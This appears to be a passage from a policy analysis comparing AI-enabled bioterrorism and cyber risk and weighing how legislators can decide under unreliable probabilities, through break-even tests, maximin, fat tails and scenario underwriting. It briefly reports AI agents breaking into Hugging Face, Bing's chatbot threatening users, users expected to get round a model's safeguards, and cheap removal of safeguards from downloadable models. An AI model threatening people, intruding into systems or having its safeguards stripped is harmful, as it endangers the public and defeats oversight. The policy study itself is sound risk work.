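Kratsios was more sceptical at an event for start-up founders, in a segment that Y Combinator (2026) titled "Which AI Risks Are Overblown?" According to MindStudio's *The White House's Real AI Fears*, he said that people had warned of AI-enabled biological weapons since about 2021 or 2022 and that the threat had not materialised. The machine-written Summify summary *Inside the White House's AI Strategy* has him making the milder claim that the alarm was "somewhat overblown". Both accounts add that he still wants the government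 to be able to test models for biological risk, so he accepts that the danger exists but disputes how urgent it is.

Righetti's two rates make it possible to check how much a quiet record proves:

- At 0.15 per cent a year, the chance of ten years without an epidemic is 0.9985<sup>10</sup>, or 98.5 per cent.
- At 1.0 per cent a year, it is 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or 90.4 per cent.

A decade without a catastrophe is likely under both rates. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely beforehand should afterwards put the chance of the lower one at 52 per cent. It would take about 270 years without a catastrophe to favour the lower rate by ten to one.

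The actual record is even less informative, because AI models couldn't do much for most of the years since 2021. OpenAI's o3 did not outscore most virologists on a test of practical knowledge until April 2025, and nobody has shown that any model has the teaching ability that Righetti's higher rate assumes. The absence of an AI-aided epidemic in 2022 is therefore almost no evidence about the risk from the models of 2026.

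Kratsios has a point against the more extreme forecasts. The top of Righetti's range for the higher rate is about 13 per cent a year, which would give only a one-in-four chance of ten quiet years. Specialists have also sounded alarms too early before. Righetti cites a 2005 survey in which experts saw a 50 per cent chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. In The Irish Times' *One screw-up ... and we will destroy any remaining trust* (2026), Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety said he anticipated a biological counterpart to Mythos, and potentially a "societal-scale bioweapon incident", within a year. He gave no probability, but a quiet 2027 would count against him if he meant something like one in three, though hardly if he meant one in a hundred.

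The same argument would have been wrong about cyber risk. Until April 2026 no AI model had completed the simulated network attack, so a sceptic could have said that autonomous hacking had been predicted for years and had not happened. Three months later, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The administration has acted as though the biological threat deserves more attention than it was getting. UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons*, which summarises a Washington Post report from August 2026, says that about 30 biosecurity specialists worked in the White House at the end of Joe Biden's presidency. Under President Trump, at times nobody there worked only on biosecurity. A small group has since taken it up, and OpenAI has briefed the White House and about six agencies. A spokesperson told the Post that the administration's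 commitment was "clear and ongoing", according to The Daily Beast's *Trump's Embarrassing Bioweapon Reversal Exposed*. The cuts are awkward for Kratsios's position, because a policy of testing models and waiting for evidence needs people to do that work.

### Whether failed plots are better evidence

Failed plots are more common than epidemics, so they should reveal a change in the number of attempts sooner. One database that Righetti uses lists 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, or about four a decade. If that rate stayed the same, the chance of eight or more cases in the next decade would be about one in twenty. If the rate doubled, the chance would be a little over half. Righetti assumes AI would double the willingness of people without biology PhDs to make an attempt. Analysts could therefore learn more about the number of attempts from ten years of plots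 than from centuries without an epidemic.

But the list is incomplete. American state and local police have no duty to report the ideologically motivated plots they stop, and some agencies prefer to keep them quiet. For one toxin, Righetti cites about eight publicly recorded incidents in the United States this century, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it, over 30 times the recorded rate. If the police published more of what they know, the count could double even if the number of plots stayed the same.

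Most of the recorded plots also didn't involve contagious diseases. Righetti's colleague Rose Hadshar looked for cases in which a science graduate might have chosen a contagious disease if they had been able to use one, and found about two. Interest also comes in waves, so a decade's total of plots could rise or fall for reasons unrelated to AI. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s, while COVID-19 did not seem to make biological weapons more attractive to Islamic State or al-Qaeda.

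The larger problem is that a count of plots measures how many people try, while AI might help more of them succeed. Investigators would need to record how far each plotter got, what stopped them and whether an AI model had solved a problem that would otherwise have ended the attempt. Some of this information exists but is spread among companies. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, which summarises a RAND report, explains that one person may question several AI models, approach several DNA suppliers and buy equipment from several vendors. Each contact looks ambiguous by itself, and no single company can put them together to see the pattern.

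Evidence about other weapons may come sooner. The Irish Times reports that, in July 2026, University of Cambridge researchers said militants of the Nigerian group Boko Haram had used several AI tools, including ChatGPT and Claude, for tasks such as designing explosive devices. This shows that an armed group will use chatbots for weapons as well as propaganda, but not that the group would choose a disease as a weapon or could make one.

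### How soon mistakes come to light

Errors about cyber risk usually surface within months. Attackers were using the ARTEX program by the month after its release, and the FBI warned about it three months later. Victims and security companies will probably notice if a developer's safeguards fail against hackers, but there may be no sign for years if they fail against someone planning a biological attack, and the developer could go on believing that they work.

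Feedback on the total harm is much slower, even for cybercrime. The $67.9 billion that Anterola and colleagues attribute to AI is just under 14 per cent of their baseline, which is less than the 20 per cent rise that Lukosiute and colleagues thought could not be detected in the data. So the yearly loss figures would look much the same whether the central estimate of AI's contribution to cybercrime was right or badly wrong. The advantage of the cyber case is that investigators can examine particular attacks, and testers can see whether a model breaks into a simulated network.

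Biology has no equivalent of that last test. In the RAND interview *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra describes how hard it is to test the risk from beginning to end. Researchers rely on "snapshots" of single stages, such as planning or laboratory work, and have to judge how the stages fit together.

Even when feedback is fast, a government may respond without careful thought. SecureBio gives the example of June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable to the public and officials feared that users would get round its safeguards. The Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to cut off foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide. Specialists had predicted for years that AI would become good at hacking, but the government still had to improvise. SecureBio expects a worse response in biology, where officials may disagree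 about which results count as dangerous.

### The physical step

A model that finds a flaw in software can exploit it from the same computer. Biology requires materials, equipment and manual work, and Guerra calls information from a model "one small step" on a long path to an attack. Anterola and colleagues express this as a multiplication, in which the chance of a successful attack is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 1 in 2 chance of getting the planning right and a 1 in 20 chance at each of two physical stages:

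- Without AI: 1/2 × 1/20 × 1/20 = 1 in 800.
- With AI that makes the planning certain to succeed: 1 × 1/20 × 1/20 = 1 in 400.
- With AI that also raises each physical stage to 1 in 4: 1 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1 in 16.

In this example, perfect planning advice only doubles the risk, while help with the two physical stages multiplies it by a further 25. Righetti's higher rate therefore depends on AI that can teach laboratory work, and models can outscore virologists on written tests without making an epidemic much more likely.

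The multiplication can also understate the risk if it uses a single number for a stage where an attacker who fails one way can try another. Developers have linked AI agents to smart glasses and robots that help researchers as they work in the laboratory, and Anterola and colleagues treat the physical barriers as an assumption that somebody has to keep checking. Specialists told Righetti that they knew of no single obstacle that blocks every attempt. They described several imperfect layers, so losing two at once would do more harm than the separate losses suggest.

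The physical step also gives governments places to intervene, such as synthesis screening, that hacking mostly lacks. These matter more because safeguards on downloadable models are so weak. Guerra's team found that several such models were comparable in ability to the best closed ones, and that their safeguards were easy and cheap to remove. Model refusals are the weakest of the available barriers to a biological attack.

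### Who can use the same tool for defence

The owner of a computer system can use a hacking model almost unchanged for defence. The model finds a flaw, the owner repairs it, and the repair can easily be copied to every other user. Kratsios told the Milken audience that Mythos was a chance to build "the strongest cyber fortress in the world". Anthropic gave companies and government agencies early access for this reason, though SecureBio calls the result an ad hoc success that depended on one company choosing to act responsibly. Defenders benefit less where organisations are slow to install repairs, and the advantage does little against fraud.

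Biological knowledge can also be used for both attack and defence. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of its models, told The Irish Times that the information behind a biological weapon is also what researchers use to make an antidote or a vaccine. But defences take time to deploy. Even if AI designed a vaccine in a day, doctors would still have to test it, factories make it and clinics give it to millions of people while the disease spread. In the first month of COVID-19, the virus reached 18 countries outside China. For this reason, SecureBio calls biological risks "offense-dominant", meaning that attack has the advantage over defence.

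Governments can narrow the gap only by preparing in advance. Britain is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in computing credits, model access and technical support from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will focus first on detecting threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*. UNN reports that the Pentagon is using AI to examine billions of possible changes to antibodies so that it can respond to new forms of coronavirus.

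Biological defence also works against natural outbreaks. Early detection and faster vaccines would save lives even if nobody attempted an attack, and natural epidemics are far more common than Righetti's once-a-century attack. Better software repair, by contrast, does little good if nobody would have exploited the flaw. Uncertainty about attackers therefore weakens the case for spending on biological defence much less than it weakens the case for restricting AI models.

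### Cases that fit neither pattern

Some cyber risks resemble the rare, enormous epidemics rather than the frequent, modest cyber losses discussed so far. Insurance shows why, because insurers rely on their customers not all suffering losses at the same time. An insurer with 10,000 customers, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a year, expects to pay $100 million in annual claims. If the losses are independent, actual claims will fall between about $80 million and $120 million in 19 years out of 20. If every customer runs the same software and a single flaw exposes them all, expected claims are still $100 million a year, but on average 99 years in 100 will bring no claims and one will bring claims of $10 billion.

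The PHP flaws of October 2026 were in software that runs most websites, so widely shared weaknesses already exist. WannaCry cost at most about $10 billion, but Amodei's forecast of AI agents taking over the internet involves losses of hundreds of billions. Trout found no company that had assembled more than about $20 billion of commercial cover, so a $300 billion loss would be about 15 times the largest amount found. Most of that loss would fall on people with no contract with the developer or its insurer.

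Much of the argument about pandemics also applies to cyberattacks of that size. Developers would not bear most of the loss, and waiting for a first case could lead to very large losses. An attack on a power grid or a hospital network could also kill people. The estimate from Anterola and colleagues leaves these disasters out almost entirely, because it holds the damage per attack constant and treats different kinds of attack as separate. In practice, a stolen password can lead to a much larger break-in, and they say that a better model would represent these connections. Until such a model exists, the $67.9 billion figure describes ordinary cybercrime, and estimates of the chance of a cyber catastrophe rest on expert judgement, as they do for epidemics.

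Two differences remain even for a large cyberattack. Smaller attacks provide evidence about parts of a larger one, such as how fast malware spreads and how long companies take to recover. People can also rebuild computers and restore data from backups, which helps repair all the damage except deaths.

The weaknesses in cryptography announced on 5 December 2026 are harder to assign to either case. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they saw no immediate threat to the public. Britain's cybersecurity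 agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*.

This capability has been demonstrated and a government agency has confirmed it, but no known attacker has used it and no victims have been recorded. By the standard Kratsios applied to biology, the threat has not materialised. Few people would call it overblown for that reason, because the agencies know the weakness exists and what it could expose.

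The case resembles biology in that outsiders can't examine the evidence and any harm could reach a great many people at once. Some of the harm might also be irreversible. If the weaknesses affect secrecy, someone who has already stored encrypted messages could read them later, even if the cryptography has since been improved. As in a typical cyber problem, though, defenders have a remedy, since the companies say the newer US standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. But replacing cryptography in millions of systems takes far longer than installing a single patch, and Anthropic and OpenAI themselves expect to finish only in the first half of 2027.

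### Whether anyone has to choose

One response is that regulators need not choose between present and future harms. The same few companies build the models that raise both concerns, and one body of testers could examine a model for hacking and for biology before its release. Kratsios argued at the Milken event that the government needed the capacity to evaluate models in many fields because the next one might excel at something other than hacking. SecureBio likewise treats the Mythos episode as a rehearsal for biology. Lessons about early access, independent testing and who may order a company to stop apply to both kinds of harm.

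The cases that fit neither pattern strengthen the argument. The split between present and future harms doesn't match the one between cyber and biology, since a takeover of the internet is still a forecast and an armed group has already used chatbots for explosives. A legislator who promised to deal only with present harms would have to ignore the cryptographic weaknesses until somebody exploited them.

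But the argument goes too far if it means the two concerns never compete. Virologists can't replace specialists in network security, and a government with money for 30 experts has to decide how many of each to hire. Officials' attention is also limited. In Washington, alarm over Mythos dominated the spring of 2026, when the White House had few or no people working only on biosecurity. A legislature mostly doesn't have to choose between the two concerns when it creates a testing body, but it does when it sets the budget. Supporters of both causes therefore have good reason to agree on the institution before they argue about how to staff it.

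## Deciding when the probabilities are unreliable

How much a legislature should spend on testers or demand of developers depends partly on how far it trusts estimates that nobody can check against events, such as the 1.0 per cent yearly chance of an AI-aided epidemic. Narayanan and Kapoor accept expected-harm calculations for biological risks but reject them for human extinction, for reasons they gave in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They republished the essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* because they thought the newer estimates were no more rigorous.

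### Which estimates the objection reaches

Narayanan and Kapoor ask how a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. A car insurer can point to past accidents among similar drivers. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to work out how often a large one should happen. Nobody has past cases of extinction through AI, or a reliable theory of how it would come about, so forecasters can offer only their judgement, and their judgements differ enormously. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave figures close to zero. The participants argued for months, but few changed their minds.

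Forecasters' track records don't show whom to believe about rare events, either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. On a one-in-a-million event, that forecaster is wrong by a factor of 10,000. Because such events are rare and the error is less than one percentage point, it hardly affects the forecaster's score. By their calculation, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to identify the worse forecaster under one common scoring method, and about a trillion under another.

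They suspect that most of the errors are overestimates. People who already fear AI are more likely to take up forecasting its dangers, and one scoring method imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens. The pair argue that unsure forecasters therefore do best to report a figure from the high end of their range. This last argument is weaker than it looks because, as they acknowledge in a note, the method rewards an unsure forecaster for reporting the average of the probabilities the forecaster considers possible, and an expected-harm calculation needs that average.

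The objection applies only partly to engineered pandemics. The model in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* draws on both historical cases and expert judgement, and the cases mostly support its baseline probability of 0.15 per cent a year. The rise to 1.0 per cent depends on how much AI would help attackers and how many more people would then try, and no past cases settle either question. A rule on developers can affect only this rise. The top of the model's range for yearly deaths is about 250 times the bottom, so the range is at least as wide as the disagreements over extinction.

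Still, researchers can narrow the biological estimate with laboratory trials, which are impossible for extinction. Analysts can also compare how the same would-be attackers perform with and without AI, but one reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that extinction forecasts lack any such comparison. Companies make their systems controllable to sell them, so nobody can say what the risk would be if they made no effort at safety.

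Tokson defends even the extinction estimates, arguing that an analyst can break the scenario into parts, find precedents for each, and multiply the probabilities. The precedents include computers that outplay people at chess, AI systems that have behaved in ways their designers did not intend, and species that people have driven to extinction. But the errors multiply too. If each of three probabilities could be five times too high or too low, the product could be 125 times too high or too low. The method suits pandemics better, because analysts can count trained biologists and natural epidemics.

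Narayanan and Kapoor can accept the arithmetic for pandemics without supporting rules on AI models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they say the risk of biological weapons is real but is no more an AI risk than an internet risk. They argue that restricting access to dangerous materials works whether an attacker uses AI or the internet. That is a good reason to control materials first, but restrictions on models could still add protection.

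Other sceptics doubt forecasts of extinction but still take catastrophe seriously. In 2026 two of them, writing in the Breakthrough Journal, discussed a RAND study that had ruled out extinction by nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads. Such a war might still kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions. The two writers want analysts to examine plausible routes to disasters of that kind, especially through deliberate misuse.

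### How much evidence a law needs

Opponents of California's SB 1047 demanded evidence for disasters far smaller than extinction. In 2024 Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from the state, and several colleagues told Governor Newsom in an open letter that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties or creating weapons. Newsom's veto message called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Seventeen researchers took a more qualified position in an article that year, asking for strong evidence of a risk when a policy was "highly committal", which presumably means costly or hard to reverse.

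Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote all three and reply that the existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published an account of what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers tend to study harms that are easy to measure. A dangerous system can also work well for a long time, as the space shuttle Challenger did through nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986. On this view, a government that refuses to act without evidence may never get it, because companies have little reason to collect and publish it unless a law makes them.

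They also point out that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries once tried to delay regulation by demanding more evidence. They print a passage from the Lofgren letter beside a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco and a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and invite readers to guess which is which. They add that five of the seventeen researchers had company affiliations that the article did not disclose.

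The complaint about undisclosed affiliations is fair, but the comparison with tobacco is weak. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already reported that smoking causes lung cancer, so anyone who called for more evidence was ignoring much of what already existed. On AI and biology, by contrast, the largest laboratory trial found that AI gave beginners no statistically reliable advantage. Lofgren described the evidence accurately in 2024, but the conclusion that the state should therefore not act needs a separate argument.

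The Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) disputes that step with examples of disasters that people could foresee without statistics. Geologists expected Mount St. Helens to erupt in 1980 after more than a century of quiet. The FBI had information before September 2001 about terrorists training for attacks with aircraft. But the geologists could study deposits from earlier eruptions and, that spring, earthquakes and a growing bulge in the mountainside. Both examples are also warnings that came true, and a fair test would include warnings that didn't, such as the experts' warning in 2005 of an attack with unconventional weapons. Mount St. Helens is best read as support for Panjabi's proposal to agree in advance on warning signs, since the geologists used such signs to decide when to act.

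Casper and colleagues narrow the dispute by separating two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules, like a ban on a food ingredient, limit what developers may do, while process rules, like required nutrition labels, govern how they do it. Not knowing how dangerous a model is can be a reason to delay a substantive rule, but it is a reason to pass a process rule that would reveal the danger. The Center for AI Policy adds that this reason for process rules would hold even if today's safety tests were "no better than junk", because regulators need the reports to design better tests.

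Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree. They recommend "evidence-seeking policies", including incident reporting, transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems and protection for whistleblowers. So the serious disagreement is over rules that would block a model's release or forbid a company to publish its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The seventeen researchers' qualification makes sense for those rules, because a law should require stronger evidence the more harm it would do if the danger turned out to be small.

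### Expected value and the break-even test

Expected value makes that sliding standard precise. A legislator multiplies the value of each possible outcome of a law by its probability, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. Because the probabilities are unreliable, it is more useful to start with a law's cost and calculate how much of the harm the law would have to prevent to justify it.

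Suppose that AI adds $100 billion a year in expected harm from epidemics, roughly the estimate in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, and that a law costs $1 billion a year. The costs and the two lower harms in this illustration are invented:

| True added harm a year | Share a $1 billion law must prevent | Share a $10 billion law must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 1% | 10% |
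| $10 billion | 10% | 100% |
| $1 billion | 100% | Cannot pay for itself |

If the estimate is right, the cheaper law covers its cost by preventing 1% of the harm. If the true harm is 100 times smaller, the law has to prevent all of it to cover its cost, and no law on developers could do that.

A legislator who doesn't know which row is true should weight each row by its probability rather than pick the most likely one. Suppose she gives the $100 billion figure a one in ten chance and the $1 billion figure nine in ten. Her expected harm is 0.1 × $100 billion + 0.9 × $1 billion = $10.9 billion, so the $1 billion law has to prevent about 9 per cent of it to justify its cost. Strong doubts about a high estimate weaken the case for a cheap law, but they usually defeat the case for an expensive one.

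The same test gives a much narrower range for cybercrime than the hundredfold one in the table. If AI adds between $14 billion and $136 billion of harm a year, a $1 billion law has to prevent between 0.7 and 7 per cent of that harm to break even. Investigators can also check the law's effect on particular attacks.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that a law's effects are uncertain in direction as well as size. They think limiting who can have powerful models might make a catastrophe more likely, because defenders would have fewer tools and many users would depend on the same few models. Suppose a law has a 60 per cent chance of preventing 3 per cent of a $100 billion harm and a 40 per cent chance of adding 3 per cent to it. On average it prevents 0.6 per cent, or $600 million a year, so it no longer covers its $1 billion cost. This is a serious objection to restricting access, but it has little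 force against a duty to report incidents, which could hardly make an epidemic more likely.

They also say that nobody can put a monetary value on limiting people's freedom because of a belief that others may reasonably reject. A legislator can leave this loss of freedom out of the calculation and, because of it, require a law's benefits to exceed its costs by a wide margin. On the figures above, a law that could plausibly prevent 10 per cent of the harm has benefits ten times its costs if the $100 billion estimate is right, but only breaks even if the true harm is a tenth of that.

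### Maximin and precaution

Some approaches do without probabilities. Under the precautionary principle, a serious possible harm can justify action before anyone has established its probability. Under maximin, a stricter version, a legislator chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Tokson recommends maximin for AI, arguing that the technology's future is uncertain and that most experts see a substantial risk of catastrophe.

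A simple case, with invented figures, shows how it works:

| | AI gives attackers no useful help | AI would help someone cause an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate | $1 billion cost | $1 billion cost, epidemic prevented |
| Don't regulate | No cost | 2.5 million deaths |

At worst, regulating costs $1 billion, while not regulating results in 2.5 million deaths. A legislator who follows maximin would therefore regulate, even if the chance of the epidemic were one in a trillion.

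The answer depends on what the table leaves out. A third possibility is that a natural epidemic breaks out after regulation has delayed the AI model that would have found a vaccine in time, so regulating could also lead to millions of deaths. If the delay causes 2.4 million deaths, maximin still favours regulating, but if it causes 2.6 million, maximin favours doing nothing. The choice depends on comparing two guessed death tolls, however unlikely either epidemic may be.

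Maximin also has a problem with regulations that might fail. If the attacker could switch to a foreign model, the worst outcome of regulating is 2.5 million deaths plus the $1 billion already spent, which is slightly worse than the worst outcome of doing nothing. Strictly applied, maximin then forbids any precaution that costs money and isn't certain to work. Few people who recommend maximin for AI would accept that, and Tokson avoids the problem by requiring only that regulation "reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk". But judging whether a risk is meaningful, or how much a law reduces it, requires some idea of the probabilities.

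In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tries to define when maximin is reasonable, using three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and find some possible outcomes of the other options unacceptable. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, which excludes merely imagined disasters.

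An engineered epidemic is a realistic threat with an unacceptable outcome, and estimates of the probability that AI would contribute to one are unreliable. Gardiner's remaining condition, that people care little about the gains they give up by being cautious, is harder to meet. People give up little if the law only requires a few weeks of testing, but they may lose cures they care about a great deal if it keeps capable models from medical researchers for years. Gardiner's conditions therefore support a light duty to test much better than a ban, even though both respond to the same danger.

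Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who once directed the White House office that reviews federal regulations, is more sceptical. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he argued that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because regulating and not regulating both carry risks and the principle would forbid both. He still thinks governments should take special measures against catastrophes whose probability they can't estimate, as long as they also consider what the measures cost and what new dangers they create.

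Sunstein returned to the subject in his 2020 article *Maximin*. He thinks maximin is generally a terrible idea for regulation, but that it can make sense when nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes and the worst one is catastrophic. His main reservation concerns technologies that might produce "miracles", his term for enormous benefits whose probability is as uncertain as that of a catastrophe. AI is an obvious candidate for both. Legislators who ignore the probability of a catastrophe have no good reason to insist on knowing the probability of the benefits.

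Narayanan and Kapoor propose another way to make policy without probabilities. They favour robust policies, which do some good, or at least no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Better disease surveillance qualifies because it also helps against natural outbreaks. One reader of their 2024 essay replied that policies should also be adequate if the risk is high. Robustness is a good test for choosing what to do first, but a legislator who used no other test would never adopt a measure that helps only if the danger is real.

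### Fat tails

An average can be a poor guide even when the probabilities are correct. Adult heights have a thin tail, meaning that extreme values become rare so quickly that they hardly affect the average. Epidemic deaths have a fat tail. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb analysed epidemics from the past 2,500 years and concluded in 2020 that the rare, enormous ones dominate the total death toll.

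Suppose the chance that an epidemic kills more than a given number of people falls tenfold each time that number rises tenfold. Epidemics that kill between 10 million and 100 million people are then a thousand times rarer than those that kill between 10,000 and 100,000, but they are a thousand times deadlier, so both groups add the same amount to expected deaths. An analyst who has seen only the smaller epidemics will miss much of the expected deaths.

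The economist Martin Weitzman took this reasoning to its extreme in a 2009 paper on climate change, with a result known as the dismal theorem. He assumed that losses grow without limit as consumption falls towards zero, and showed that having little data about how widely outcomes vary is enough to give their distribution a fat tail. The severity of extreme losses then rises faster than their probability falls, so the expected loss is infinite.

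If an analyst lists hypothetical disasters, each half as likely as the one before but three times as bad, each adds 1.5 times as much to the expected loss as the one before. The total grows without limit as the list gets longer, so the estimate depends on where the analyst stops. Weitzman took the infinite expected loss as a warning that cost-benefit analysis of catastrophes can depend almost wholly on assumptions about the extremes, where there are no data, and not as a reason for societies to spend everything they have on prevention.

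William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, replied that the theorem holds only if people are strongly averse to risk, the tail is very fat, and society cannot learn of the danger and act in time. He also objected that, under Weitzman's assumption about losses, a society would pay almost any amount to remove even the tiniest chance of losing everything, and no society behaves like that.

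For epidemics, the theorem's infinity disappears once the analyst counts only people now alive, because an epidemic can't kill more than about 8 billion. But Nordhaus's point about learning applies less well to epidemics. Climate change unfolds over decades, so governments can change course as evidence arrives, whereas a new disease can spread abroad within weeks. Learning about an engineered epidemic has to happen before it starts, through tests of AI models and agreed warning signs. The fat tail is therefore a reason to gather information early, but it doesn't justify unlimited spending.

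Engineers who manage the risk of rare disasters don't rely on averages alone. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) notes that nuclear regulators require defence in depth, meaning several separate protections so that one failure isn't enough to cause a disaster, and expect operators to state the uncertainty in their estimates. Governments could apply defence in depth to biological risks without first settling the probability, by combining safeguards on models with synthesis screening and disease surveillance. They would still have to decide how much to spend on each, and expected value is the only one of these rules that helps them compare amounts.

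### Pascal's mugging

A last worry about expected value is that people can use it to justify almost anything by naming a large enough disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the case for making extinction everyone's top priority to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is rational to believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs any finite loss.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a version without infinities in a 2009 dialogue, *Pascal's Mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal to hand over his wallet, and promises to use magic powers to repay him with 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that this is true at one in ten quadrillion. His expected gain is then 100 days, which is worth more to him than the wallet, so he hands it over. If he had named a lower probability, the mugger could have promised more days.

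There is no agreed probability at which this worry begins. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed treating any chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero, because a healthy man of 56 ignores a chance of about that size that he will die within a day. Modern regulators use much lower thresholds. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) cites the aviation standard of one in a billion as a product of expert consensus. Regulators apply it to each hour of flight for failures that would destroy an airliner. Airliners fly tens of millions of hours a year, so the standard allows a chance of a few per cent that one such failure happens somewhere in a year. Regulators therefore already act on yearly risks of about 1 per cent to prevent the loss of a few hundred lives.

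A 1 per cent yearly chance of an epidemic is far larger than the tiny probabilities in Pascal-style arguments. It is 100 times Buffon's threshold, and over a decade it amounts to nearly one chance in ten. Even the baseline of 0.15 per cent is 15 times the threshold. Critics can reasonably say that the 1 per cent estimate is wrong, but a sensible person would not ignore a chance of that size.

An ordinary cost-benefit calculation can also rule out weak laws long before the probabilities become absurdly small, without a special rule for tiny probabilities. The average epidemic in Righetti's model would cost about $22 trillion, so a law that costs $1 billion a year and removes a tenth of the risk pays for itself only if the yearly chance of an epidemic is above about 1 in 2,200. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000, the law would cost more than it saved.

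Pascal's mugger succeeds because there is no limit to what he can promise. At $8.75 million per life, the deaths of all 8 billion people would cost about $70 quadrillion, so a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of that has an expected cost of $70 million. Even then, a $1 billion law against it would not be worthwhile. Pascal's problem arises only when people add the value of countless future generations, and the case for regulating AI because of engineered pandemics doesn't depend on that value.

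### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Each of these methods starts from a list of things that could go wrong. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Dark Speculation* (2025) that this list is incomplete for frontier AI, because no one has thought of some of the possible disasters. They also warn against assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen, which Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

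Their remedy is to have one team write a detailed scenario of a disaster and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely it is and how much it would cost. The agency running the exercise adds these estimates to those for disasters that have already happened, publishes the result, and commissions another scenario. The expected yearly loss is the sum, over all scenarios, of each one's frequency times its average cost.

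Suppose, with invented figures, that an imagined scenario would happen once in 50 years and cost $500 billion, an average of $10 billion a year. An analyst who relies on past events and picks up only a fifth of that risk from casual reading counts $2 billion and misses $8 billion. Carpenter and colleagues show mathematically that neglecting imagined scenarios in this way makes estimates of both the average loss and its variability too low.

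The US Treasury gives insurers a precise description of a terrorist attack that has never happened and asks how much they would have to pay. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) calls for the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

Carpenter and colleagues separate the people who write disaster scenarios from the underwriters who estimate their frequency, to guard against fear as well as neglect. A vivid story can make a disaster seem likely, but underwriters who had no part in writing it can give it a frequency close to zero. Insurers' estimates of the risk of nuclear accidents were better than those in an official study, but insurers had their own money at stake, unlike an underwriter who only fills in a government form.

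The terrorism exercise is a weaker precedent than it seems, because insurers in it mainly estimate what a given attack would cost, while the dispute about engineered pandemics is mostly about how likely one is. Underwriters would have to estimate that likelihood too, with no claims to check it against. The mathematical model assumes that their errors about cost average out to zero, and that an analyst who ignores scenarios can't do better by accident. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the first assumption, since they expect errors about AI disasters to be overestimates. Carpenter and colleagues consider anxious underwriters, and find that one inflated estimate can push the total past the point at which a regulator would halt a technology, particularly in the early rounds.

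They also note that their model treats disasters as independent, though attacks often come in clusters and damage to a power grid spreads to other industries. They add that malicious people could learn from published scenarios, so some scenarios might have to stay secret, which would make the estimates harder to check. They warn regulators not to adopt the strictest response merely because somebody has imagined something horrific. The proposal is a formal argument that nobody has tested on AI, and they say the way to find out whether it is useful is to try it.

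Researchers have already begun writing scenarios without underwriters. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (October 2026) described a "pre-mortem" in which Casper and others at Harvard's Belfer Center assume that a major AI-enabled terrorist attack has happened and work out how it might have come about. They expect the attacker to use either a poorly safeguarded closed model or a downloadable one. That helps a government decide where to look, but an underwriter would still have to estimate how often such an attack would happen.

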